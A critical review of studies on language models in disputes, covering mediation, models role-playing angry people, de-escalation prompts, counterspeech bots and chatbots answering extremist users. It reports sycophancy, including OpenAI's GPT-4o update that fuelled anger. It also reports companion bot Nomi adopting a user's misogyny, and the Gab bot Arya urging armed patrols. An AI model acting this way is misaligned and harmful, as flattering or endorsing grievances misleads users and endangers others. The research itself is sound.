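Mediation studies come closer to real anger than chats about party politics do. Much of the research uses an invented dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer thinks the seller sent the wrong one, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. In such disputes, people often respond to anger with more anger until one of them walks away.

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (March 2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 of these disputes between people. After each exchange, it rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10 without knowing how the dispute would end. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.16 in those that ended with one, and they were higher when the parties had reported more frustration. The researchers then showed 106 people one intervention by the model and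 one by an untrained human, without saying which was which. Seventy-one people preferred the model's intervention and 35 preferred the human's.

Observers' preferences don't show that a message would have calmed anyone, so the researchers collected 98 live disputes with untrained human mediators and compared each mediator's actions with what GPT-4o would have done. Among mediators who timed their interventions more like the model, 11 percent of disputes ended without agreement, compared with 29 percent among the rest. This is weak evidence for the model's judgment. A human and a model will both tend to stay silent in an easy dispute, so their timing could match because the dispute was going well.

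*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026) reports a trial in which a model mediated live disputes. All 164 participants played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. The researchers randomly assigned each dispute an AI mediator built on GPT-5, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Another model rated the emotions in the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. For disputes without a mediator, it rated the messages just before and just after the points where the AI mediator would have stepped in.

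| Mediator | Disputes | Seller or buyer walked away |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% |

Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after messages from the AI mediator. It did not fall significantly after messages from human mediators, or at the matching points in disputes without a mediator. Walk-away rates were also lower with the AI mediator, but with about 55 disputes in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

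The emotional effect appears in the data, but it is smaller and less certain than the paper's title suggests. The "negative emotion" measure combined anger, fear and sadness. The model's ratings correlated moderately with human ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for fear (0.03) or sadness (0.10). For anger alone, the difference between the three conditions fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the drop may also have a simpler explanation. A seller who has just received a concrete proposal from a mediator can respond to that instead of the buyer's last insult, and so may sound calmer for one message without feeling calmer.

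The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. One of its messages offered a choice between a brief apology with store credit and a return for a full refund. A typical human message told both sides that they would have to compromise, without saying how. The AI's advantage may therefore be that it can write a detailed offer within seconds, and a trained mediator might do as well. Hale and Gratch did not test professional mediators, and their participants were arguing over an imaginary jersey with a buyer played by a machine.

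Other recent work on mediation is further removed from live disputes. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, had models write calming messages for heated Reddit threads, but judged them by scoring, simulated users and comparison with human messages. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested a model that helps people prepare for a dispute between roommates. Its two studies had 38 and 22 participants, who reported on their own preparation but did not go on to negotiate.

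### Information or a friendly manner?

Lira Luttges and colleagues favour the explanation that synthetic contact works because the bot corrects a false picture of the other side, rather than because it is pleasant and people extend their liking for it to the party. They had a model score 4,012 conversations from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The opposing-party bots averaged 2.83 on how far the content contradicted stereotypes, and the pet bots averaged 1.33. Differences in empathy and friendliness were much smaller. In the third experiment, the pet bot was slightly more empathic than the Republican bot and about as friendly, but it did not increase warmth toward Republicans.

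That comparison is good evidence that a friendly chatbot isn't enough. The rest of the content analysis is less convincing. Under the scoring rules, any bot that represented no social group got the lowest mark for contradicting stereotypes, so the pet bot was bound to score near 1. In the fourth and fifth experiments, the researchers changed the instructions for the opposing-party bot. They told it to be warm, admit its own side's mistakes and acknowledge what was reasonable in the other view, but they still told the pet bot to debate and look for points of argument. The opposing-party bot predictably scored higher on friendliness and empathy, so those two experiments can't distinguish between the explanations.

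The second experiment tests this more directly because it measured both beliefs and warmth in the same people. Democrats whose beliefs about Republicans became more accurate also warmed to them more, with a correlation of 0.22. Republicans showed no such correlation (−0.01) but still grew warmer toward Democrats, so correcting beliefs about the environment can't be the whole explanation.

Other experiments varied the bot's manner or the format. Zhu and colleagues instructed some bots to debate to win and others to look for common ground. The two styles did about equally well when participants argued for their own view, but the cooperative bot did better when they had to argue against it (d = 0.26). Manner may therefore matter more when the task is uncomfortable.

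For *GroupEnvoy* (2026), Hata, Chujo and colleagues gave Japanese students the views of Chinese students at their universities, either through a chatbot or in a document. Both the chatbot and document groups improved on most measures, with no significant difference between them. This would fit the information itself causing the improvement, but with only 17 students the study could have missed a large advantage for the chatbot. It also had no control group that received no information.

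The strongest evidence that manner matters comes from the old GPT-3 experiment, where the rewordings changed the tone of messages but not their topics. Partners felt more respected and became somewhat more respectful of opponents. The strongest evidence that information matters comes from Kim and colleagues, whose bots were all civil. An opponent who agreed had a larger and more reliable effect than an equally polite one who disagreed, so courtesy alone doesn't explain the result. But agreement is also flattering, so the bot could have earned some goodwill just by taking the participant's side.

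What people learn about their opponents probably matters more than how nicely the bot writes, but the two are hard to separate. In one conversation from the third experiment, a Democrat described traditional values as "being closed minded and putting others down." The Republican bot replied that many people in the party were not dismissive of others and wanted to find common ground. The scoring model classified this reply as contradicting a stereotype, although it contains no checkable facts. A courteous answer from a Republican is itself new information to someone who expects Republicans to be closed-minded.

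## Simulated quarrels and tests of the models' own conduct

When a user insults a chatbot, the chatbot is a party to the quarrel rather than a mediator, and its next message can increase the user's anger or let it subside. Friedman and colleagues found that an angry complaint on eBay tended to draw an angry response.

### How anger grows or fades in a typed dispute

Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, tracked anger message by message in 2,025 typed disputes between people. Participants argued over a basketball jersey in an invented quarrel that mediation researchers also use, and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for getting what they wanted. GPT-4o divided the emotional content of each message, read in context, among labels such as anger, fear and compassion. Its anger scores correlated moderately (0.54) with participants' own reports of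 frustration.

Buyers started out angrier than sellers in both failed and successful disputes, and the two kinds of dispute began to differ just after the first round. In failed disputes, sellers answered the buyer's anger with their own and both sides grew angrier. In disputes that ended in agreement, sellers stayed calm and the buyer's anger faded. Those sellers also expressed more compassion at the start, and buyers returned it. Overall, 19 percent of disputes ended without agreement, compared with 33 percent in the quarter with the most reported frustration and 6 percent where frustration was lowest.

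A quarrel can escalate this way without any swearing. In one dispute, the buyer politely asks for a refund, and the seller offers $50 and demands an apology. The buyer mentions a screenshot of the original listing, and the seller calls him a liar. The buyer then threatens to report the seller to the Attorney General, and the seller walks away without a deal.

Nobody assigned the sellers to be calm or angry, so the pattern doesn't prove that calm replies work. A seller who has already decided to give a refund has little to be angry about, and the refund itself would soothe the buyer. Still, the order of events fits the idea that whoever receives the first angry message, as a chatbot with a hostile user does, has a lot of influence over what happens next.

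### Models that play angry people

Models can write very angry messages when the role calls for it. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had four models act out the jersey dispute, each playing both buyer and seller. They compared 250 disputes per model with 248 between people, and gave the models personality profiles and priorities that matched the human participants'. They then used a classifier to score the anger in each message and combined the scores into one figure per dispute.

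All four models expressed more anger than people did. The average anger score was 0.29 for people, about 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the highest of the four. Claude also had the shortest disputes of any model, so longer arguments don't explain its high score. The classifier may partly explain it, if the models' messages name feelings more openly than people's do.

Claude almost never walked away from a dispute, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53 percent of its disputes. Among people, angrier disputes more often end without agreement, but Claude wrote furious messages and then accepted a deal, probably because it had nothing at stake. The models' anger also varied less from one dispute to the next than people's did. Both differences could make results misleading in any experiment that uses a model in place of an angry person.

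The researchers had the models play someone with a grievance, so the results don't show how these models treat their own users.

### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, tested whether ChatGPT returns rudeness, as people do according to the reciprocity principle. They used five arguments over parking spaces that bystanders had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each step, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 everything said so far and asked it to write the next line and explain its choice.

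Each turn received a rudeness score. A conventional insulting or threatening phrase added two points, each insulting word added one, and the word "you", aimed at the other person, added one more. The score was also adjusted for length. "Idiot" scores about 3, and the same word with "you" and a swearword in front of it scores about 5.

ChatGPT's lines were less rude than the real ones overall, mainly because it used fewer swearwords. It relied more on sarcasm and other indirect rudeness, which appeared in 27 percent of its turns and 9 percent of the human ones. When one man threatened to smash another's glasses into his face, the other man replied with an obscenity in the real exchange, while ChatGPT's reply mocked him as a "real tough guy". But ChatGPT's rudeness rose by about one point every 15 turns. It eventually produced "you speccy little gobshite", a British insult for someone who wears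 glasses, and a threat to scratch a car with a key.

Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that rudeness building up in a conversation can override a model's training to be civil. They call the conflict between acting morally and acting like a human the "AI moral dilemma" and doubt that it has a solution.

The obvious objection is that ChatGPT was playing a part. The prompt was "Give me the most plausible response by Xn to Yn", where X and Y stood for two people in the film. When people have been swearing at each other for several minutes, the most plausible next line is often an insult, and a novelist who wrote that line wouldn't be insulting anyone. Tantucci and Culpeper reply that they never asked ChatGPT to reproduce the human conversations, only to respond to each turn on its own. But they were still asking ChatGPT what a particular person would say.

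ChatGPT's explanations support the objection. In one, it called its line "the projected reply" and listed the options open to speaker C, as an analyst would when describing someone else's argument. It also sometimes asked the researchers to confirm that the material was for academic work. Accurate prediction would also explain the rise in rudeness over time, since real disputes of this kind get ruder.

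The predictions weren't always accurate, however. When a second driver joined one dispute, ChatGPT predicted a more hostile remark than she actually made. It had her say "Jesus, get a grip", but the real woman said "Excuse me" and asked the man to move.

The experiment therefore shows that ChatGPT's training didn't stop it from writing abuse for a character. That is a concern for companion apps, where the model always plays a character, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary assistant will insult a user who insults it. A better test would have users abuse the assistant directly, without giving it a role. Tantucci and Culpeper cite one study closer to this, in which ChatGPT was less engaged when answering rude prompts than polite ones but wasn't clearly rude itself. The replayed films also can't show whether ChatGPT's lines would have calmed or inflamed anybody, because the responses of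 the people in them were already fixed.

### Instructions based on nonviolent communication

Developers can also instruct a model to lower the temperature. *Nonviolent communication* is a method that the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed for people in conflict. It asks them to describe what happened without judging it, to name the feelings and needs involved, and to make requests that the other person can refuse. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* turned the method into a system prompt with seven rules:

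- Describe observable facts and don't guess at other people's motives.
- Acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing blame.
- Don't sort people into right and wrong or good and bad.
- Never encourage humiliation or public shaming.
- Don't push the user to confront someone as the default.
- Offer options instead of telling the user what to do.
- Ask about missing details before giving advice.

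The researchers tried the prompt on three small open models, with 500 invented conflicts at work, at home and in the community. In each conflict, a simulated user complained to the assistant, and the two talked for five turns. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, then scored how the user's mood had changed. A score of −2 meant the user had become hostile or refused to talk, 0 meant the user repeated the same grievances, and +2 meant the user was working on a solution or had regained control of their emotions.

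The table gives the share of conversations that ended with a score below zero, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the seven rules.

| Assistant | Least resistant user | Medium user | Most resistant user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% → 2.8% | 26.0% → 20.0% | 64.4% → 56.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.6% → 1.2% | 34.6% → 31.0% | 70.0% → 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.8% → 1.4% | 18.4% → 17.6% | 83.8% → 76.4% |

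The rules helped slightly in every pairing. With Mistral-7B and the medium user, four fewer conversations out of 500 escalated, which could easily be chance. With the most resistant user, 37 fewer escalated, and in most of those 37 the user calmed down, but more than three quarters of all the conversations still ended with the user angrier than at the start. With the other two assistants, most of the conversations that no longer escalated left the user neither calmer nor angrier.

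With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a second judge, the improvement for Mistral-7B with the most resistant user was slightly larger, from 85.6 to 74.0 percent. This judge also gave the rules a higher average score in all nine pairings.

### What is lost when models play the user and keep the score

The simulated users in this experiment all had the same instructions, so their differences in "resistance" came from the models that played them: a small one that calmed down easily, a medium one, and Llama-3.1-8B, which kept complaining. The table therefore compares how three models respond to sympathy, and nobody has shown that any of them resembles a stubborn person.

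The researchers also told the simulated users to write one or two short sentences, avoid inventing new events and escalate only "slightly". Real people can swear, bring up old grievances or leave the conversation. The simulated users were angry at other people, such as a late employee, so the experiment provides little evidence about users who are angry at the assistant.

An example in the paper shows how a transcript can get a good score even if the user hardly calms down. A simulated manager is fuming about an employee's late work. The assistant that follows the rules advises him to talk to the employee "in a non-confrontational way" and to focus on specific behaviours. He agrees to try this, which the researchers count as significant de-escalation, but he has mostly repeated the assistant's words, and two messages later he is still worried and asking about consequences. In the conversation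 without the rules, the manager says he doesn't want to seem to be attacking anyone, and he also ends up worried. A reader who didn't know the scores might see little difference between the two conversations.

The paper's account of this case doesn't match its transcripts. According to the main text, the ordinary assistant went straight to practical solutions and the manager responded with threats. In the transcript, the assistant begins by acknowledging the manager's frustration, and he never threatens anyone. The example is therefore poor evidence for the paper's explanation that users calm down when the assistant acknowledges their feelings before offering solutions.

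Using a model as the judge adds another problem, because it can only read the words, and models trained on similar text may associate the same wording with calm. Hale and Gratch found only moderate agreement between a model's anger ratings and people's. If the rules lead the assistant to use therapeutic language, the simulated user may copy it and the judge may score it highly, though nothing in the process corresponds to a person's pulse slowing down.

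As with toxicity scores, comparing two prompts cancels out faults that affect both equally, so simulations are a reasonable way to screen out bad instructions before a test with people. They can't show how large the benefit would be, or whether the manager would have been kinder to his employee the next morning.

### Sympathy for someone who is angry at somebody else

The prompt's second rule, "Validate emotions, not attacks on others", addresses a danger that the score may not capture. If an assistant agrees with a furious user that his sister is selfish, it may calm him for now but make him less likely to call her.

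OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o with this fault in April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update tried to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to prefer agreeable replies, and the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. OpenAI gives no figures on how many people became angrier, so its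 account is evidence about how the model behaved and not about its effect on users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. The 2025 preprint includes a test on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they weren't at fault in 51 percent of cases.

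The preprint also describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues set the bot either to endorse the person's actions or not to. People who talked with the sycophantic bot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger (2.04 and 1.45 points) in an earlier experiment, in which 804 people read about an invented conflict and one reply from a model. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may partly explain these effects. People also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the sycophantic bot more.

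These results don't quite show that sycophancy makes people angrier. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure anger, and they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts. In the experiment with invented conflicts, the comparison reply sided with the Reddit voters, who thought the person was wrong. Part of the difference could therefore come from honest criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than from flattery making them less willing.

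Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic bot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives and took no side. Cheng and Lee also worked on this study. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic bot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame is a different outcome from willingness to apologize, so both results can be right, but this one is a reason to doubt that a single agreeable chat turns people against someone.

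Repeated chats may have a slower effect. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a bot every other day or had no bot. By the end, those with the sycophantic bot were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), but they spent just as much time with other people. When another 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging bot without knowing which was which, 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A developer who trains a model on what users like will therefore tend to make it more flattering, as OpenAI did.

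A user can also cite a chatbot's agreement in a quarrel. In interviews for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a young American described asking ChatGPT about a conflict before he confronted the other person, when the chatbot had only his side of the story. "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident," he said, and he would offer to let the other person ask it too.

### Users who move toward extremism

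Agreement is most dangerous when the grievance is against a whole group of people. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested how ten chatbots respond to users with such grievances. They work at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, and AISI funded the project. Two analysts played users who were hostile to Jews, women or migrants. Some of these users were only curious or aggrieved, others already held extremist beliefs, and the most serious wanted to act on them. Every chatbot went through 18 conversations of ten messages each, for a total of 1,800 replies.

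The analysts scored each reply for risk, from 1 (clearly discourages harm) to 5 (endorses or facilitates harm). Arya, a chatbot from the far-right platform Gab, averaged 4.2. The other nine averaged 1.7, and about one in 30 of their replies scored 4 or 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average, 1.1. Dukić and colleagues write that it was the only one to de-escalate consistently. It recognized where the whole conversation was heading and suggested that the user talk to people he trusted.

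The analysts recorded separately whether a reply showed sympathy for the user's feelings and whether it mainly accepted his claims without challenge. The table leaves out Arya and lists the chatbots that showed the most and least sympathy among the other nine.

| Chatbot | Replies that show sympathy for feelings | Replies that mainly accept the claims | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.ai | 44% | 21% | 1.6 |
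| ChatGPT-5.1 | 43% | 3 to 7% | 1.4 |
| Grok 4 | 16% | 3 to 7% | 1.3 |
| Nomi | 16% | 49% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 14% | 24% | 1.9 |

Sympathy for the user's feelings was not associated with higher risk. ChatGPT showed it in more than four replies out of ten and never scored 4 or 5 for risk. Risk scores rose with acceptance of the user's claims, partly because the scoring guide gives more points to replies that validate harmful beliefs. Sympathy isn't built into the score in that way, so these figures suggest that a chatbot can tell someone his anger is understandable without agreeing about whose fault it is.

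Among the nine chatbots other than Arya, average risk rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi, a companion app, changed most, by 1.5 points. In one conversation, it first rejected the user's views on women but had adopted them by the tenth reply. Replies were about as cautious with users who wanted to act (average risk 1.7) as with curious users (1.8).

The method may partly explain the rise over ten messages. After two fixed opening messages, the analysts worked from a loose script with prepared follow-up questions. When a chatbot accepted harmful ideas or reasoned inconsistently, they wrote their own questions to test it harder. A chatbot that made mistakes early could therefore face harder questions later. Real users may also press a chatbot, but they lack an expert's skill at finding its weaknesses.

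Dukić and colleagues report that none of the chatbots encouraged violence outright and that nearly all replies on the subject opposed it. But Lena Slachmuijlder, in *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* (2026), quotes Arya telling a user who feared crime by migrants, "Arm your household now," and suggesting a patrol of "trusted White men". She also points out that the study evaluated the chatbots' replies, not changes in people. The analysts weren't extremists, so nobody could become more or less hostile. These scores are more trustworthy than a judge model's because humans gave them, but Claude's result still doesn't show that it can talk anyone out of an extremist belief.

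### What developers tell models to do with abusive users

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public set of rules for how its models should behave. Under the April 2025 version, which Tantucci and Culpeper quote, the assistant should respond with the user's emotional state in mind and never downplay the user's experience. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI noted that the Model Spec also discourages sycophancy, and said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. When a user is angry, the two rules together are close to the advice from nonviolent communication to acknowledge the feeling without necessarily endorsing the accusation.

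Anthropic gives its models more freedom to object. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should feel free to set boundaries openly when a user is malicious or keeps abusing it. Some Claude models can also end a conversation in Anthropic's consumer apps, an option introduced in August 2025 with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for rare and extreme cases.

The model may end a chat only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic also instructs it not to end a chat when someone may be about to harm themselves or others. After a chat ends, the user can't send more messages in it, but can start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message.

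Anthropic gave its models the option to end a chat out of concern for their possible welfare, which it considers an open question. It did not offer the option as a way of calming people. Ending a chat de-escalates a quarrel only if the person becomes less hostile, and he might instead open a new chat angrier than before.

Some evidence suggests that abuse of a chatbot carries over to people. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), participants worked with ChatGPT and then wrote an email to a subordinate who had skipped a required test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT for poor work wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it (2.08 against 1.21 on the researchers' hostility rating). The difference could come from blame making people harsher or from praise making them kinder. If blame is responsible, a model that lets a user insult it may make him more hostile to his colleagues.

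Ending the conversation has a drawback when the user is a danger to others. In the extremism test, Gemini ended one conversation, and Replika sometimes changed the subject, once by thanking the user for a pair of jeans. Replies that refused to engage had an average risk of 1.6, compared with 1.2 for detailed replies that challenged the user and offered help. Dukić and colleagues also point to the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI had blocked the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent activity but had not told the police. Nobody can know whether a different reply would have changed what happened. But the block didn't keep the attacker from using other chatbots, and it ended a conversation in which ChatGPT might have tried to dissuade them.

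## Field experiments with abusive users

Foote and colleagues held private conversations with people who had just posted abuse on Reddit, then followed their comments for four weeks. Many of the conversations went well, but the participants' behaviour didn't measurably change.

The experiment ran from August 2023 to April 2024 in seven communities with between 464,000 and 37 million members, including r/aww, r/india and r/futurology. The researchers had approached the moderators of 58 communities. Of the 893 people who agreed to take part, they assigned 553 to a chatbot and 340 to the control group. The bots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at first and on GPT-4 later.

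### Two ways to start the conversation

In the first wave, the invitation told people that an algorithm had flagged their removed comment as toxic, and asked whether they wanted to talk about it. The bot then quoted the comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" From there, three bots followed different instructions, though all had to be kind and empathetic:

- The default bot helped people understand why the comment was inappropriate.
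- The storytelling bot did so through stories about the dangers of toxic comments and the benefits of changing.
- The norms bot explained how the comment broke the community's rules, which were in its prompt, and could point out that most members never post such things.

Participants often became defensive, so the researchers changed their approach for the second wave. The new invitation asked people to talk about how they interact on Reddit, without mentioning a particular comment. One bot opened by asking what makes an online conversation productive or unproductive. Another asked whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of. Both then had the same instructions to be casual and friendly and to help the person reflect without judging them.

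### Calmer conversations

The conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side over 21 minutes. The bots never replied in anger, even when users swore at them or tried to derail them, as one user did by demanding that the bot role-play as a snail. Users who tried to provoke the bots usually got bored and left. These conversations are better evidence about ordinary assistants than the insults ChatGPT wrote for filmed parking disputes, because here real people abused a bot that wasn't playing a character.

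The researchers labelled every conversation in which the person had answered the bot's first question. Between the two waves, the share with some hostility fell from 29 to 11 percent, and the share with some self-reflection rose from 12 to 34 percent. One participant reflected without remorse, saying they enjoyed venting "from the safety of a keyboard". Another called the chat cathartic and promised to spread less toxicity, and a third described being lonely and lashing out when strangers online rejected them.

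The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two waves, so the new opening may not explain all of the improvement. About 20 percent of people accepted the first invitation and only 9 percent the second. I made a rough calculation from the published figures, leaving out a share of invitations for the control groups. In both waves, about 2 in every 100 invitations led to a reflective conversation, but the number that led to a hostile one fell from about 5 in 100 to fewer than 1.

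The gentler approach therefore avoided hostile conversations but didn't produce more reflective ones per invitation. This could be because the angriest people ignored the second invitation. The softer opening probably helped too, since people in the first wave complained that the bot was condescending, but the data can't separate the two causes.

### The month after the conversation

People were randomly assigned within each wave, so the comparison with the control group is sound. The table combines the bots in each wave and gives 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. A negative number means the outcome was lower among people assigned to a bot than in the control group.

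| Outcome | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity (standard deviations) | −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.15) | 0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Share of comments that were toxic (standard deviations) | −0.04 (−0.28 to 0.19) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Another comment removed (percentage points) | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | 0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) |
| Account suspended (percentage points) | not measured | −0.8 (−6.3 to 4.6) |
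| Total comments (standard deviations) | 0.04 (−0.20 to 0.27) | 0.05 (−0.10 to 0.19) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The intervals allow for a modest improvement but not a large one, such as a fall in toxicity as big as the gain in warmth after Democrats chatted with a Republican bot (d = 0.58). In the second wave, about 58 percent of the control group had another comment removed within four weeks. The results fit a true fall to 51 percent, which moderators would welcome, about equally as well as a rise to 66 percent.

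The result for suspensions is even less informative. About 10 percent of the control group lost their accounts, and the interval includes the possibility that the bots cut that share by more than half.

These comparisons include everyone assigned to a bot, but about one in nine people in the first wave and one in four in the second never answered the bot's opening question. The effect on people who did talk could therefore be somewhat larger than the intervals indicate. No single bot stood out. The storytelling bot had the most promising result, with the share of people who had another comment removed 7 percentage points lower, but the interval runs from 20 points lower to 6 points higher.

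### Why behaviour may not have changed

Some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Those who were reflective in the chat didn't behave better afterwards than the others, which suggests that their reflection wasn't a sign of real change. In the first wave, they were 13 percentage points more likely to have another comment removed, although the margin of error runs from 5 points less likely to 30 points more likely.

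The same result could come from sincere people who failed to follow through. Many participants already knew that their comments were toxic, so they didn't need a bot to persuade them. One explained that when somebody is stubborn or rude, "I'll generally behave a similar way back." This is the reciprocity principle, and a chat with a bot does little to stop strangers from provoking this person later. Foote and colleagues suggest that later bots could ask for commitments, send follow-up messages or let people reverse a ban by taking part in good faith.

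Another explanation, which the researchers find compelling, is that the people who had good conversations rarely posted abuse anyway and so had little to improve. Earlier research on Reddit found that more than two-thirds of the accounts behind extremely toxic comments post them only occasionally. In this experiment, people whose earlier comments were more toxic did have more hostile conversations, but the link is weak. The paper's text reports an increase of 0.8 in the probability of hostility, while its regression table implies about 0.08 for the same difference in earlier toxicity. More toxic people were also not significantly less likely to reflect.

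Comment removals also count against this explanation. In the control groups, 70 percent of people in the first wave and 58 percent in the second had another comment removed within a month. Moderators remove comments for reasons other than abuse, but there was clearly room for removals to fall. The explanation is more plausible for average toxicity, which is hard to lower in someone who writes one vicious comment among a hundred harmless ones.

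The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also several generations behind today's, and laboratory experiments have found large differences in persuasiveness even between versions of one model. The experiment is not a good test of whether a better model would have helped, because the researchers switched models as new ones came out instead of assigning them at random. A newer model might well keep people talking for more than three messages, but it would still have to influence what they do days later, in an argument it isn't part of.

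Self-selection alone can't explain why the bots had no measurable effect, because the control group had volunteered too. The volunteers may have been the easiest people to help, in which case the bots would do worse with everyone else. Or they may already have resolved to behave better, leaving the bots little to add. Both groups had also had a comment removed and read an invitation to discuss their conduct. If those experiences improve people's behaviour, comparing the groups wouldn't show it.

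### Public replies to hateful posts

Counterspeech, a reply that challenges a hateful post, can reach people who would never agree to a private chat. Hemphill and colleagues used bots to reply to insults on Reddit, and the replies reduced how often users insulted others. Replies that expressed appreciation worked best, while some other strategies did poorly. The team left out communities about mental health, sports, gaming and men's rights after a pilot study suggested that the bots would be unwelcome there.

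Those replies were fixed, but a language model can tailor a reply to each post, which might be more persuasive. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in June and July 2024. They found hateful posts by keyword, checked them by hand and randomly assigned the people who posted them to five groups. The final analysis included 2,664 people.

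One group got no reply. Two groups got a fixed message that either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences for the author's job and relationships. The other two groups got the same two kinds of message, but Meta's Llama 3 wrote each one in response to the author's post. All the replies came from accounts that looked like ordinary users'. The researchers then tracked the authors for two weeks.

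| Reply | Authors who deleted the post | Hateful posts per author afterwards | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Fixed warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Llama 3, appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Llama 3, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjusting for differences between users, Bär and colleagues found that those who got the fixed warning wrote roughly one fewer hateful post than those who got no reply (p = 0.022). No other reply significantly reduced hateful posts, and none significantly changed toxicity compared with no reply.

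The evidence that the model's replies backfired is mixed. Their only significant harm compared with no reply was that users who got Llama 3's appeal to empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete the post. The fixed appeal reduced deletion by almost as much, 2.6 points, so the problem may be appeals to empathy rather than the model. In direct comparisons, Llama 3's warning led to 0.84 more hateful posts than the fixed warning, and its appeal to empathy led to more toxicity than the fixed appeal.

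The researchers made 18 such comparisons, so about one should look significant by chance even if no reply had any effect. Four looked significant, none by a wide margin. It is safer to conclude that tailoring didn't help, since both the benefit of the fixed warning and the harm from the tailored replies need to be confirmed in another experiment before anyone relies on them.

Bär and colleagues suggest that people recognized the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them, but they didn't ask the recipients. The wording may also have mattered. The fixed warnings were about the internet in general, for example that "today's post could easily become tomorrow's regret". Llama 3's replies tended to begin with what was wrong with the post, much as the first Reddit bots began with the removed comment. Some of its warnings were also implausible, such as one about possible legal repercussions,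 sent to someone who had called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite.

### Replies that look persuasive to other people

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers had versions of an older model, Llama 2, write replies to 128 toxic Reddit comments about politics. Some versions saw only the comment. Others also saw the preceding conversation or the commenter's earlier comments, or were trained further on Reddit discussions or existing counterspeech. Almost 4,800 online workers then rated replies from seven of the versions on a five-point scale.

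The raters thought a reply based on the conversation and ten of the author's earlier comments was more likely than the basic reply to make the author more civil. When the raters could see the context themselves, they rated only the reply based on the conversation alone as significantly more likely than the basic reply to do this.

The two studies measured different outcomes. The raters in the 2026 study guessed how a reply would affect the person who had written the comment, but nobody sent the replies to those people. A bystander may admire a reply for rebuking an abuser, and the abuser may resent it for the same reason. Cima and colleagues describe their result as perceived persuasiveness, not as evidence that anyone changed. The raters also agreed very little with one another.

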